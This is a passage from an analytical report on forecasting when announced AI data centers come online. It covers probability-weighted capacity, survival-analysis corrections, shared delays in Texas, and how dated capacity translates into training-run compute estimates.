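F describes only sites that opened. If *p* is the chance, judged at the milestone, that a site will ever open, the formula becomes

P(online by *t* | not online by *s*) = *p*[F(*t*) − F(*s*)] / [1 − *p*F(*s*)].

With *p* = 0.9, the site that crews began clearing 18 months ago has a chance of

(0.9 × 0.375) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.375) = 0.3375 / 0.6625 = 0.51.

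Multiplying 60% by 0.9 would give 54%, which is slightly too high because 18 months without an opening is some evidence that the developer has given up. That evidence raises the chance that the site will never open from 10% to 0.1 / 0.6625, or 15%.

Estimating *p* is harder than estimating F. Developers rarely announce that they have abandoned a site, and work can resume after a long pause, as it did at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus. A forecaster with old records can avoid this problem by taking every site that was at a given stage on some past date and counting how much of that capacity was online a year later, because that figure already accounts for abandoned sites.

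### Adding up the sites

If site *i* has capacity *cᵢ* and a chance *qᵢ* of being online by the chosen date, then

expected capacity = the sum of *cᵢ* × *qᵢ* over all sites.

The table applies this to an invented list of 15 GW of announced capacity. The percentages are invented too.

| Latest evidence | Announced capacity | Chance of being online within a year | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
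| Cooling installed | 2 GW | 90% | 1.80 GW |
| Structures up | 3 GW | 60% | 1.80 GW |
| Land cleared | 4 GW | 15% | 0.60 GW |
| Permits only | 6 GW | 2% | 0.12 GW |
| Total | 15 GW | | 4.32 GW |

The expected total is about 4.3 GW, or 29% of what developers announced. Sites with structures or cooling make up a third of the list but supply 3.6 GW of the expected capacity. If the true chance of coming online within the year were 40% instead of 60% for sites with structures, the expected total would fall by 0.6 GW. Doubling the chance for sites with only permits would add 0.12 GW. For a one-year forecast, new satellite images are therefore most valuable at sites with structures but no cooling.

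On a much longer list, the projects at the earliest stages can make up most of the total. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that requests to connect large loads in the United States exceeded a terawatt, up from more than half a terawatt in December. Two percent of a terawatt is 20 GW, roughly what their firm, SemiAnalysis, expected to open in 2026. Most of these requests are less advanced than a project with permits, and many have no real project behind them. In Texas, SemiAnalysis classed 311 GW of the more than 410 GW requested as "phantom" demand. Even a tiny percentage is too high for phantom requests, so a forecaster has to remove them before applying a percentage to the rest.

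### Finished builds make construction look too fast

A forecaster who calculates F from finished data centers leaves out the slowest ones, because they are still under construction. The error is larger when the industry is growing quickly, because most sites are then recent and only the fast ones have had time to open. The eight campuses in the example had all opened, so the 60% is probably too high for this reason as well.

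The standard correction is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Take five invented sites. Three opened, after 12, 18 and 24 months. The other two are still under construction, one 15 months after clearing and the other 30 months after. The median of the three finished builds is 18 months. To include the other two, the forecaster works out at each opening what share of the sites still being followed remained unfinished:

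- At month 12, one of five sites opened, which leaves 4/5, or 80%, unfinished.
- At month 18, one of three opened, because the 15-month-old site has no record that far. The unfinished share falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%.
- At month 24, one of the remaining two opened, and the share falls to 53% × 1/2 = 27%.

F is one minus the unfinished share, so F(18) is 47% and the median is 24 months. Using only the finished builds would give 67% and 18 months. The method assumes that recent sites will take about as long as older ones, which may be wrong if designs are changing.

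SynMax used a cruder correction in its 2025 forecast of Texas load, applying the longest timelines from a sample of completed projects (*ERCOT's August Flatline*, 2025). This makes most forecasts too late, since few sites take as long as the slowest one, and it still doesn't allow for sites slower than any completed so far.

The bias may also explain part of the five-month improvement that SynMax found among projects due in 2025. Projects still under construction are left out because they have no final build time, and SynMax also excluded the longest delays. Excluding the fastest tents has the opposite effect. Outsiders can't tell how much of the five months would remain after correcting for this without knowing how many projects SynMax excluded at each end.

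### Sites slip together

Expected capacity is an average, and the actual total can be well above or below it. If the 15 GW in the invented example consisted of 150 sites of 100 MW each, and delays at each site were independent of delays at the others, the errors would largely cancel. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of its typical distance from the average, would be about 0.4 GW.

Now suppose that half of all years are good and half are bad, depending on equipment supplies. In a good year, the four chances in the table are 95%, 80%, 25% and 3%, and in a bad year they are 85%, 40%, 5% and 1%. They average to the same percentages as before, so the expected total is still 4.3 GW. But about 5.5 GW would open in a good year and 3.2 GW in a bad one, and the standard deviation would be 1.2 GW, three times as large as before. Adding more sites to the list would not reduce this uncertainty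 much, because the same shortage would affect them all.

Many causes of delay are shared across sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold three to four years of output from their main lines of electrical equipment, so a problem at one factory could delay many campuses. They also describe a labor shortage severe enough that companies at Abilene pay inflated wages and house workers on site. Executives at Ascend told Utility Dive that the main limit on new load in Texas is how fast developers can build power plants.

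The Texas governor's order of August 3, 2026, held up many projects at once. ERCOT (2026) paused approvals to energize data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. It counted 17 projects that would be affected by the end of the year, having completed every other step in its process. Their combined peak demand was expected to reach 6,608 MW over five years. Even if each project had a 50% chance of slipping, a model with independent delays would put the chance of all 17 slipping at 1 in 131,072.

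The order could also have delayed projects due in 2027. ERCOT studies the grid's stability every quarter, and a large load must be in the right study before it can energize. Because ERCOT had postponed classifying projects, none could meet the conditions for the next two studies. ERCOT asked the utility commission for an exception so that six loads totaling about 1,959 MW could still energize in the first quarter of 2027, and up to 6,874 MW more in the second. BloombergNEF, which Patel cites, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of load. Smaller sites were exempt from the pause. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 data centers and crypto mines between 25 and 75 MW, totaling about 8.8 GW. Under ERCOT's August timetable, the results of its checks were due on December 10.

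To allow for shared delays, a forecaster can simulate the whole list many times. In each run, site *i* opens at

Tᵢ = *mᵢ* + D + *eᵢ*,

where *mᵢ* is its expected date, D is a delay drawn once and applied to every site, and *eᵢ* is a separate delay for that site alone. The spread of the totals across runs then includes both kinds of uncertainty. In practice there could be several shared delays, such as one for each state's grid and one for each major supplier.

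DNV used scenarios instead. Rosenberg and colleagues checked samples of projects covering 55% of the capacity in their main database, gave each project a starting year, and scaled the results up to the rest of Texas. Their high case starts projects a year earlier where possible. The low case delays them by one or two years and adds some risk that they are never completed.

| Installed capacity in Texas, including crypto mines | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
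|---|---|---|---|---|
| High case | 10.2 GW | 30.7 GW | 39.9 GW | 45.8 GW |
| Base case | 10.2 GW | 14.7 GW | 35.8 GW | 44.8 GW |
| Low case | 10.2 GW | 13.7 GW | 19.4 GW | 44.8 GW |

Shifting all the dates together changes the 2027 total by about 20 GW but hardly changes the 2030 total. The base and low cases are nearly identical by 2030, so the risk of abandonment in the low case evidently removes almost no capacity.

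The base case also looks much too high for 2027, when it adds 21 GW. The same researchers counted 3.2 GW added in Texas between August 2024 and July 2025, and SynMax's nationwide count of projects opening through 2027 was just under 35 GW. The low case, which adds less than 6 GW in 2027, is more plausible.

### Sites that nobody has found yet

Some of the capacity that opens will be at sites missing from the forecaster's list. For a forecast one year ahead, these are mostly sites already under construction that the forecaster has overlooked. Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus. It also thinks that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. For a forecast three or four years ahead, construction has not started at most of the missing sites.

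Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so dividing tracked capacity by 0.46 gives an estimate of the world total. If tracked sites hold 10 units, the world total is about 22, or between 13 and 33 using the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval. This corrects only for sites already running. The database could cover a larger or smaller share of next year's new capacity, and Epoch AI gives no figure for that share.

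IIR's list gives a more direct measure. Projects missing from it supplied nearly as much capacity as the listed projects that opened on time. Adding capacity for missing projects in the same proportion would almost double the 4.3 GW in the invented example. That would be too much for a forecaster who checks satellite images carefully and has already found most of the sites under construction.

For later years, Rosenberg and colleagues stop counting sites and instead divide published forecasts of national capacity growth among counties, using statistical relationships with population, electricity prices, fiber lines, and existing and planned data centers. This method gives Texas 42 GW in 2030, about 3 GW less than the base case above, even though it should capture projects that nobody has announced yet and the base case includes only projects identified by 2025. Either some of those identified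 projects won't be built by 2030 or the national forecasts are too low. The researchers estimated the counties' shares from only one year of changes, a year of exceptional growth.

### How the main forecasters set their dates

SynMax comes closest to the probability method by giving each project an earliest, a median and a latest date, though only the median has an obvious probability (50%). In July 2026 it added a date that moves within this range as weekly satellite images show faster or slower progress, according to SynMax's *The WPI Online Date Is Live*. About 8 GW of projects had such a date at launch, and more than 22 GW qualified for one. The adjustment should help account for slow construction, but images of a site won't reveal other causes of delay, such as a missing gas pipeline.

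Epoch AI publishes a single date for each step in a site's capacity. It includes a planned data center only if construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of being completed, which limits most of its forecasts to the next two or three years. Adding up single dates treats each building as certain to be closed before its date and certain to be open after it. In the invented example, a forecaster using each site's most likely date would get a total of 5 GW instead of 4.3 GW. They would count all the capacity at sites with structures or cooling, because each of those sites has a better than even chance of opening within the year, and none of the capacity at other sites. Single dates are easier to check afterward, but adding them up gives no range for the total.

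SemiAnalysis puts early-stage projects in 2028 or later and leaves improbable ones out of its timelines. This has little effect on accuracy for the coming year. In the example, dropping the sites that have only permits would lower the total by 3%. Over four years, the effect could be much larger because a sizable minority of those sites might open. For that period, SemiAnalysis has to assume how many early projects will succeed, even if it can't say which.

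The three firms' totals are also hard to compare. SynMax reports total facility power and includes crypto mines in its Texas figures, while Epoch AI's site logs give IT power.

### Texas in the summer of 2026

In January 2026, SynMax used its method to forecast how much new load would reach the Texas grid by August. The listed dates, which came from IIR according to SynMax's *Power Market ISO 2026 Summer Analysis*, implied 4.7 GW of new data center demand, about half of it from crypto mines. According to SynMax's *ERCOT 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* (2026), satellite images showed too little construction for much of this to arrive on time. SynMax judged 349 MW "highly likely" to miss its date and another 2,740 MW "likely" to, or 3.1 GW in all. That left 1.6 GW, perhaps half of it for uses other than crypto.

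SynMax reached 1.6 GW by treating every doubtful project as late and every other project as on time. Weighting by probability gives a higher number. In SynMax's back-check, 99% of the capacity in the most doubtful group missed its date, as did 79% in the next group and roughly 9% of the rest. If the Texas groups correspond to those, the expected capacity is

349 × 0.01 + 2,740 × 0.21 + 1,611 × 0.91 ≈ 2,045 MW, or about 2 GW.

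ERCOT's monthly figures give a rough idea of how much approved load sites actually use. By January, ERCOT had approved 8,787 MW of large loads to energize, and the sum of each site's highest demand that month was 4,049 MW (ERCOT, 2026). By July, it had approved 9,456 MW, and the sum had risen by only 321 MW, to 4,370 MW (ERCOT, 2026).

New data centers draw far less than their full capacity, so 321 MW of added load could come from much more than 321 MW of new capacity. In Rosenberg and colleagues' sample, the average site's daily peak was about 20% of its approved connection during the first 1,000 days of computing. At that rate, 1.6 GW of new capacity would add about 320 MW of load, 2 GW would add 400 MW, and 4.7 GW would add 940 MW.

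The first of these nearly equals the observed growth, but the match is partly luck. The sum of the peaks was 3,966 MW in June, so the rise in July alone was larger than the rise since January. The total also includes factories, and the closure of a crypto mine can offset the load from a new data center. FactSet's *ERCOT Prices Remain Steady Despite Record Load* (2026) reports that the highest load at two substations beside the Abilene campus was about 400 MW above its 2025 maximum, the largest addition in Texas up to late August. If more than 321 MW of that increase came after January, load at Abilene grew by more than ERCOT's entire total, and the combined load at the other sites fell.

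The evidence makes it unlikely that close to 4.7 GW opened by August, so SynMax was probably right that most of the listed capacity would be late. But the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the true figure was 1 GW, 1.6 GW or 2 GW. That would require a list of the sites that opened, which SynMax does not appear to have published.

One site on the list, Shackelford County, has a clearer outcome. IIR gave June 30, 2026, as the opening date for its first building. On January 12 the building had foundations but no structure, and SynMax thought it very likely to miss that date. SynMax's earliest opening date was August 23, 2026, and its median was September 30, 2027, almost 25 months after the date SynMax gave for land clearing. In September, SemiAnalysis still described the start of operations as imminent, so the building had missed June 30. But if SemiAnalysis was right, the building was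 on course to open close to SynMax's earliest date and many months before its median.

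## From dated capacity to forecasts of training runs

The date a building opens is the earliest that a developer can train a model on its chips. A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data, and the number of operations in it, called training compute, has been one of the best predictors of what the model can do. Forecasters therefore use dated capacity to estimate how large a run could be and when it could start.

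### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = peak operations per second × share of the site used × utilization × duration.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve during the run. They lose the rest waiting for data, recovering from faults and so on.

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene, with all eight buildings open, has a peak of 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. If OpenAI used the whole campus at 30% utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run would take

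2.02 × 10²¹ × 1 × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is about 260 times the training compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Only the peak comes from evidence about Abilene. The other three numbers are assumptions:

- Using the whole site is an upper limit. Epoch AI warns that companies do not necessarily devote a data center to one run.
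- Forecasters usually assume 30 or 40% utilization. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, uses both figures in different places.
- The 100 days is a round number, close to the three months that Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, assumes for the largest models. Runs have been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't pay, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms.

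A training run on Blackwell chips completes half as many operations in the same time if it needs 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. The table shows results for Abilene under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Operations |
|---|---|
| Whole site, 30% utilization, 100 days, 8-bit | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Same, but 40% utilization | 7.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Same, but nine months (270 days) | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Same, but half the site, or 16-bit arithmetic | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
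| Same, but only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Half the site and 16-bit arithmetic | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Whole site, 40% utilization and nine months | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |

The highest figure is more than 14 times the lowest. Whether the last two buildings are open changes the result by only a quarter, so for a site this far along, better construction evidence would barely narrow the range. Construction evidence is more useful for dating the run.

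### The record for a single site

The largest site limits how big a training run a developer can do in one place. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, since xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Colossus 1 in August 2024. The trend is based on about ten records. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates to reflect its usual errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

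The trend still holds after Epoch AI's later correction for the idle tents at Prometheus, which removes two of the records. A fit to the remaining points gives growth of about 3.5 times a year, still a doubling roughly every seven months.

Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. In a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Campos and Cottier found that the record for IT power had grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. The difference implies that computing per watt at the record sites rose about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.34-fold annual improvement that Pilz, Rahman and colleagues found in an older dataset covering 2019 to March 2025. In that dataset, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their power doubled every year. Growth at the largest sites therefore seems to have sped up since, though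 Pilz, Rahman and colleagues measured 16-bit performance.

Part of the seven-month trend comes from companies putting more of their chips in one place. The largest site can't grow faster than chip sales forever, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

In the June analysis, Epoch AI also projected that no data center would have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected record capacity to return to trend around the end of that year, when QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion were due. The table compares the June figures with the latest ones, using Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* and its logs for the other two sites.

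| Site | Projected in June 2026 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 | 1.48 million by late November 2026; 1.82 million in February 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Buildings 1 to 3 | 990,000 H100e in November 2026 | 510,000 on December 31, 2026 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, complete | 3.5 million H100e in November 2027 | 2.25 million in November 2027 |
| Hyperion, first phase | 3.7 million H100e in January 2028 | 4.14 million in January 2028 |

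As Epoch AI projected, no other site has overtaken Colossus 2 so far. But the pause in the record hasn't happened, because Colossus 2 itself kept growing. Epoch AI now lists it at 1.475 million H100e, close to the roughly 1.4 million that Epoch AI's trend line gives for the end of November 2026. Epoch AI's August log projected 1.82 million for February 2027, which would keep the site close to the trend until then.

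The record is more likely to fall behind the trend later in 2027. The trend line reaches about 4.5 million by mid-November, twice what Epoch AI now expects from Cedar Rapids. It reaches just over 5 million by January 2028, when Hyperion would have about 80% of that, so catching up depends mainly on Hyperion.

The dates for both sites are uncertain. Those for Cedar Rapids come from a QTS spokesperson, who said in July 2025 that the two phases should be finished in late 2026 and late 2027. On October 23, 2026, the first three buildings had all their chillers, but the cars and trucks beside them suggested that commissioning was still under way. The shells of Buildings 4 to 6 also looked complete. Adding Epoch AI's usual 150 days to that October date gives March 2027 for those three buildings, about eight months before the date Epoch AI uses. But they may not have power by then. A QTS shell company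 has requested 616 MW from the grid, which matches the first phase, and the full campus would need more than twice as much.

Hyperion's date comes from a Meta blog post. Epoch AI expected new power stations for a 1.8 GW load to be in service there by December 1, 2026, and the first two buildings already had most of their cooling in April. Some buildings could therefore open well before January 2028, although Epoch AI's log lists the whole first phase as starting on one day. But Epoch AI assumes the full phase will open alongside three gas turbines, which it thinks will serve as backup, and the pipeline meant to fuel the utility's plants isn't due until February 2028.

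### What a delay costs

If the record doubles every seven months, its size *t* months from now is R × 2^(t/7), where R is today's record. If every site that could set a record opens *d* months late, the record at that time is R × 2^((t − d)/7). Dividing one by the other gives the cost of the delay:

2^(d/7).

| Delay | Computing capacity lower by a factor of | IT power lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
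| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The last column uses the ten-month doubling time for power. ERCOT's correction for late projects in Texas is 180 days, or about six months. If every project were that late, a forecaster who took developers' dates at face value would overestimate the record by a factor of 1.8. That factor would be 1.5 with the slowest growth rate in Epoch AI's simulated range and 2.3 with the fastest.

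When only one site is late, the shortfall depends on the capacity of the next-largest site. If Hyperion slipped from January to July 2028 and Cedar Rapids opened on time, the record until July would be 2.25 million H100e instead of 4.14 million, again a factor of about 1.8. If Cedar Rapids were late too, the largest site might be Crusoe's Goodnight campus, which Epoch AI's June chart showed at 2 million H100e for October 2027, and the record would be lower by a factor of 2.1.

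A short delay at part of a campus has a much smaller effect on a run's total compute. Suppose OpenAI began a 100-day run at Abilene on November 1, 2026, with six buildings, and added the last two on November 18. It would lack a quarter of the capacity for 17 days and lose about 4% of the run's total compute. This assumes that engineers can add chips in the middle of a run, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some effort.

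### Why a larger site may not mean a larger run

Developers also need chips to serve users and to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, experiments took most of the research share, leaving less than half for final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing.

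This doesn't rule out a run that uses all of Abilene, because OpenAI has many other sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that OpenAI's capacity could grow about fourfold in 2026, to roughly 7 million. Abilene's million would be around 15% of that, so OpenAI could train there and serve its users from elsewhere. Colossus 2 is a harder case because SpaceXAI, which owns the chips, shares them with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The site's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to how large a run any one of them could do.

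A training run can also span more than one site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. Clusters can be close together, so this does not show that either run spanned distant sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described joining whole campuses into one training cluster as uncommon and proven only below the largest scale. But power shortages give developers a reason to try. In its report on scaling through 2030, Epoch AI estimated that a single campus of 1 to 5 GW could support a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, and that a network of sites across the United States could support one of up to 2 × 10³⁰.

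The same building can provide very different amounts of compute depending on its chips. Epoch AI's current estimates imply about 790 H100e per megawatt of IT power at Amazon's New Carlisle campus and 1,240 at Abilene. Hyperion, which should open with newer chips, would have about 2,540. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million H100e to 2.25 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It now expected the owner to install older B300s in place of some of Nvidia's coming Rubin chips. The opening date stayed the same, but the forecast fell by 39%, nearly as much as a six-month delay would lower the record.

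Rubin chips also complicate the comparison between sites. They perform 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, according to Nesov, while earlier Nvidia chips perform twice as many. Hyperion would have four times Abilene's capacity in 8-bit operations. In 16-bit operations, it would have less than twice Abilene's capacity if all its chips are Rubins, as its computing per megawatt suggests. A forecast for Hyperion therefore depends heavily on whether Meta can train its largest models in 8-bit arithmetic.

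The public usually sees a model months after its training run ends. Epoch AI allows one quarter between research spending and model release when it compares companies' spending with the resulting models. A 100-day run across all of Abilene that started on November 1, 2026, would end on February 9, 2027, and the model would appear around May.

Ignoring this lag can greatly overstate a model's training compute. Epoch AI had published test results for GPT-6 Astra, the model trained at Abilene, by September 16, 2026. Six buildings were open by then, enough for 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 30% utilization. But even with no time for testing, a 100-day run had to begin by June 8 to finish by September 16. The 42% of the campus that Oracle had delivered by June 10 would support 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations. With three months for testing, the run would have started in March, when only two buildings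 were open, enough for 1.3 × 10²⁷. These figures are rough because OpenAI may have trained for longer, added chips during the run or used other sites.

The lag may sometimes exceed a year. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models sized for the compute available in 2024 appeared only in late 2025 and names Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as likely examples. Neither company has published its model's size, so this is an informed guess.

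### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of future training runs belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon automates AI research. Dean wrote its compute forecast. It starts from chip production and makes no use of construction dates, but the arithmetic is similar. For a run from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean assumed a world stock of 18 million H100e, of which the leading company used 9% and devoted 40% of that to training:

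18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 = 648,000 H100e.

Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Eight months at 30% utilization gives about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is Dean's figure for the run.

| Run ends | Dean's forecast, in 16-bit operations |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Dean's forecast of supply was good. Dean expected 18 million H100e to be available by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts 20.2 million sold through that year. Dean also expected the leading company to use an average of a million H100e during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e over the year, which is consistent with that average.

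The training runs seem to have been smaller than Dean forecast. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half of what Dean expected by May 2025. Developers publish little about their runs, so there may have been larger ones. Nesov guesses that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations to pretrain. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Dean expected it to take about half of training compute in 2025. Half of the run Dean forecast for February 2026, converted to 8-bit operations, is about 4 × 10²⁷, three times Nesov's guess. Dean's main error was apparently overestimating how much of its computing a company would put into one run.

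Dean's forecast for March 2027 implies that a single training run would use about 1.9 million H100e for a year, starting in April 2026. Colossus 2 had 556,000 H100e that April, and even now no site has 1.9 million. A developer could meet the forecast only by combining several sites.

### Forecasts that use sites and lead times

Nesov's estimates draw more directly on actual sites. They assume three months of pretraining at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic.

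| Models of | Pretraining power | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

Abilene's dates are consistent with Nesov's use of it as an example for 2027. If all eight buildings were open by November or December 2026, a three-month run could produce a model during 2027. For 2028, Nesov assumes that a company with 10 GW in total at the end of 2027 uses 3 GW for pretraining, possibly with Blackwell chips. None of the leading sites in Epoch AI's projections has 3 GW of IT power by then. But at Epoch AI's estimated capacity, Hyperion could do 2.6 × 10²⁸ operations in three months because it has newer chips. Meta could match the 2028 estimate at a single site if Hyperion opens in January. If it opens in the autumn, the model would probably not appear until 2029.

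The later rows are much less certain because they depend on SemiAnalysis's forecast of worldwide capacity and on chips that Nvidia has not yet released. They also show growth slowing, from 15-fold between 2026 and 2028 to 11-fold over the following three years.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one reason to expect slower growth. It defines lead time as the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model, and estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year. A company can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about six months, but a data center costing a few billion takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, so longer projects also delay later investment decisions. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI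 would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but allowing for lead times moved that date to about 2035.

The slowdown has not happened yet. Based on spending, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2 times a year, but OpenAI plans to spend about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Epoch AI also gave Hyperion as an example of a long lead time, with 1.5 GW expected in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects 1.6 GW of IT power there in January 2028, about two years earlier. OpenAI's plans do suggest some slowing. If it reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5 times a year since 2025, compared with three times a year before that.

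Epoch AI's argument applies to a company's total computing, so training runs could keep growing quickly for a while if companies gave them a larger share. Their growth also depends on how long they last. Training compute for the largest models has grown by a factor of about 4.8 a year since 2020, including a factor of 1.4 from longer runs. Epoch AI expects run length to reach its economic limit of about nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to a factor of about 3.4 a year, almost the same as the growth of the largest site. Over two years, training compute would grow by a factor of 12 instead of 23. Developers could make up the difference only by using more sites, using a larger share of each, or building faster, so construction dates would matter more than they do now.

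### Algorithms, data and reinforcement learning

Some researchers think that the size of the largest run matters less than it used to. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by about three times a year, with a range of two to six. That is close to the record site's growth of 3.3 times a year. A developer whose site opens a year late can therefore train a better model than it could have a year earlier, but a rival whose site opened on time will also have the better algorithms.

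A shortage of data could also reduce the benefit of a larger site. *Slowdown After 2028*, another LessWrong post, estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations could make good use of 400 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including a lot of junk. Developers can repeat data several times without much loss, but Nesov expects models in 2028 to have less than a quarter of the unique data they could use.

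Reinforcement learning also makes training less dependent on a single site. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and the developer trains it to favor the approaches that worked. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which separate sites can do with little traffic between them, so the developer's total capacity matters more than the capacity of its largest campus. Dean expected reinforcement learning and other later stages to use 60% of training compute in 2026 and at least 90% in 2027.

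H100-equivalents are also a poorer measure for reinforcement learning, because it involves generating text, which depends heavily on how fast chips can read their memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A forecast of reinforcement learning based only on H100-equivalents could therefore be too low.

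Late sites may still slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said that developers need experiments to be sure of an algorithm before committing to a large run. If a new campus is late, a company may have to choose between delaying the run and taking chips from those experiments.
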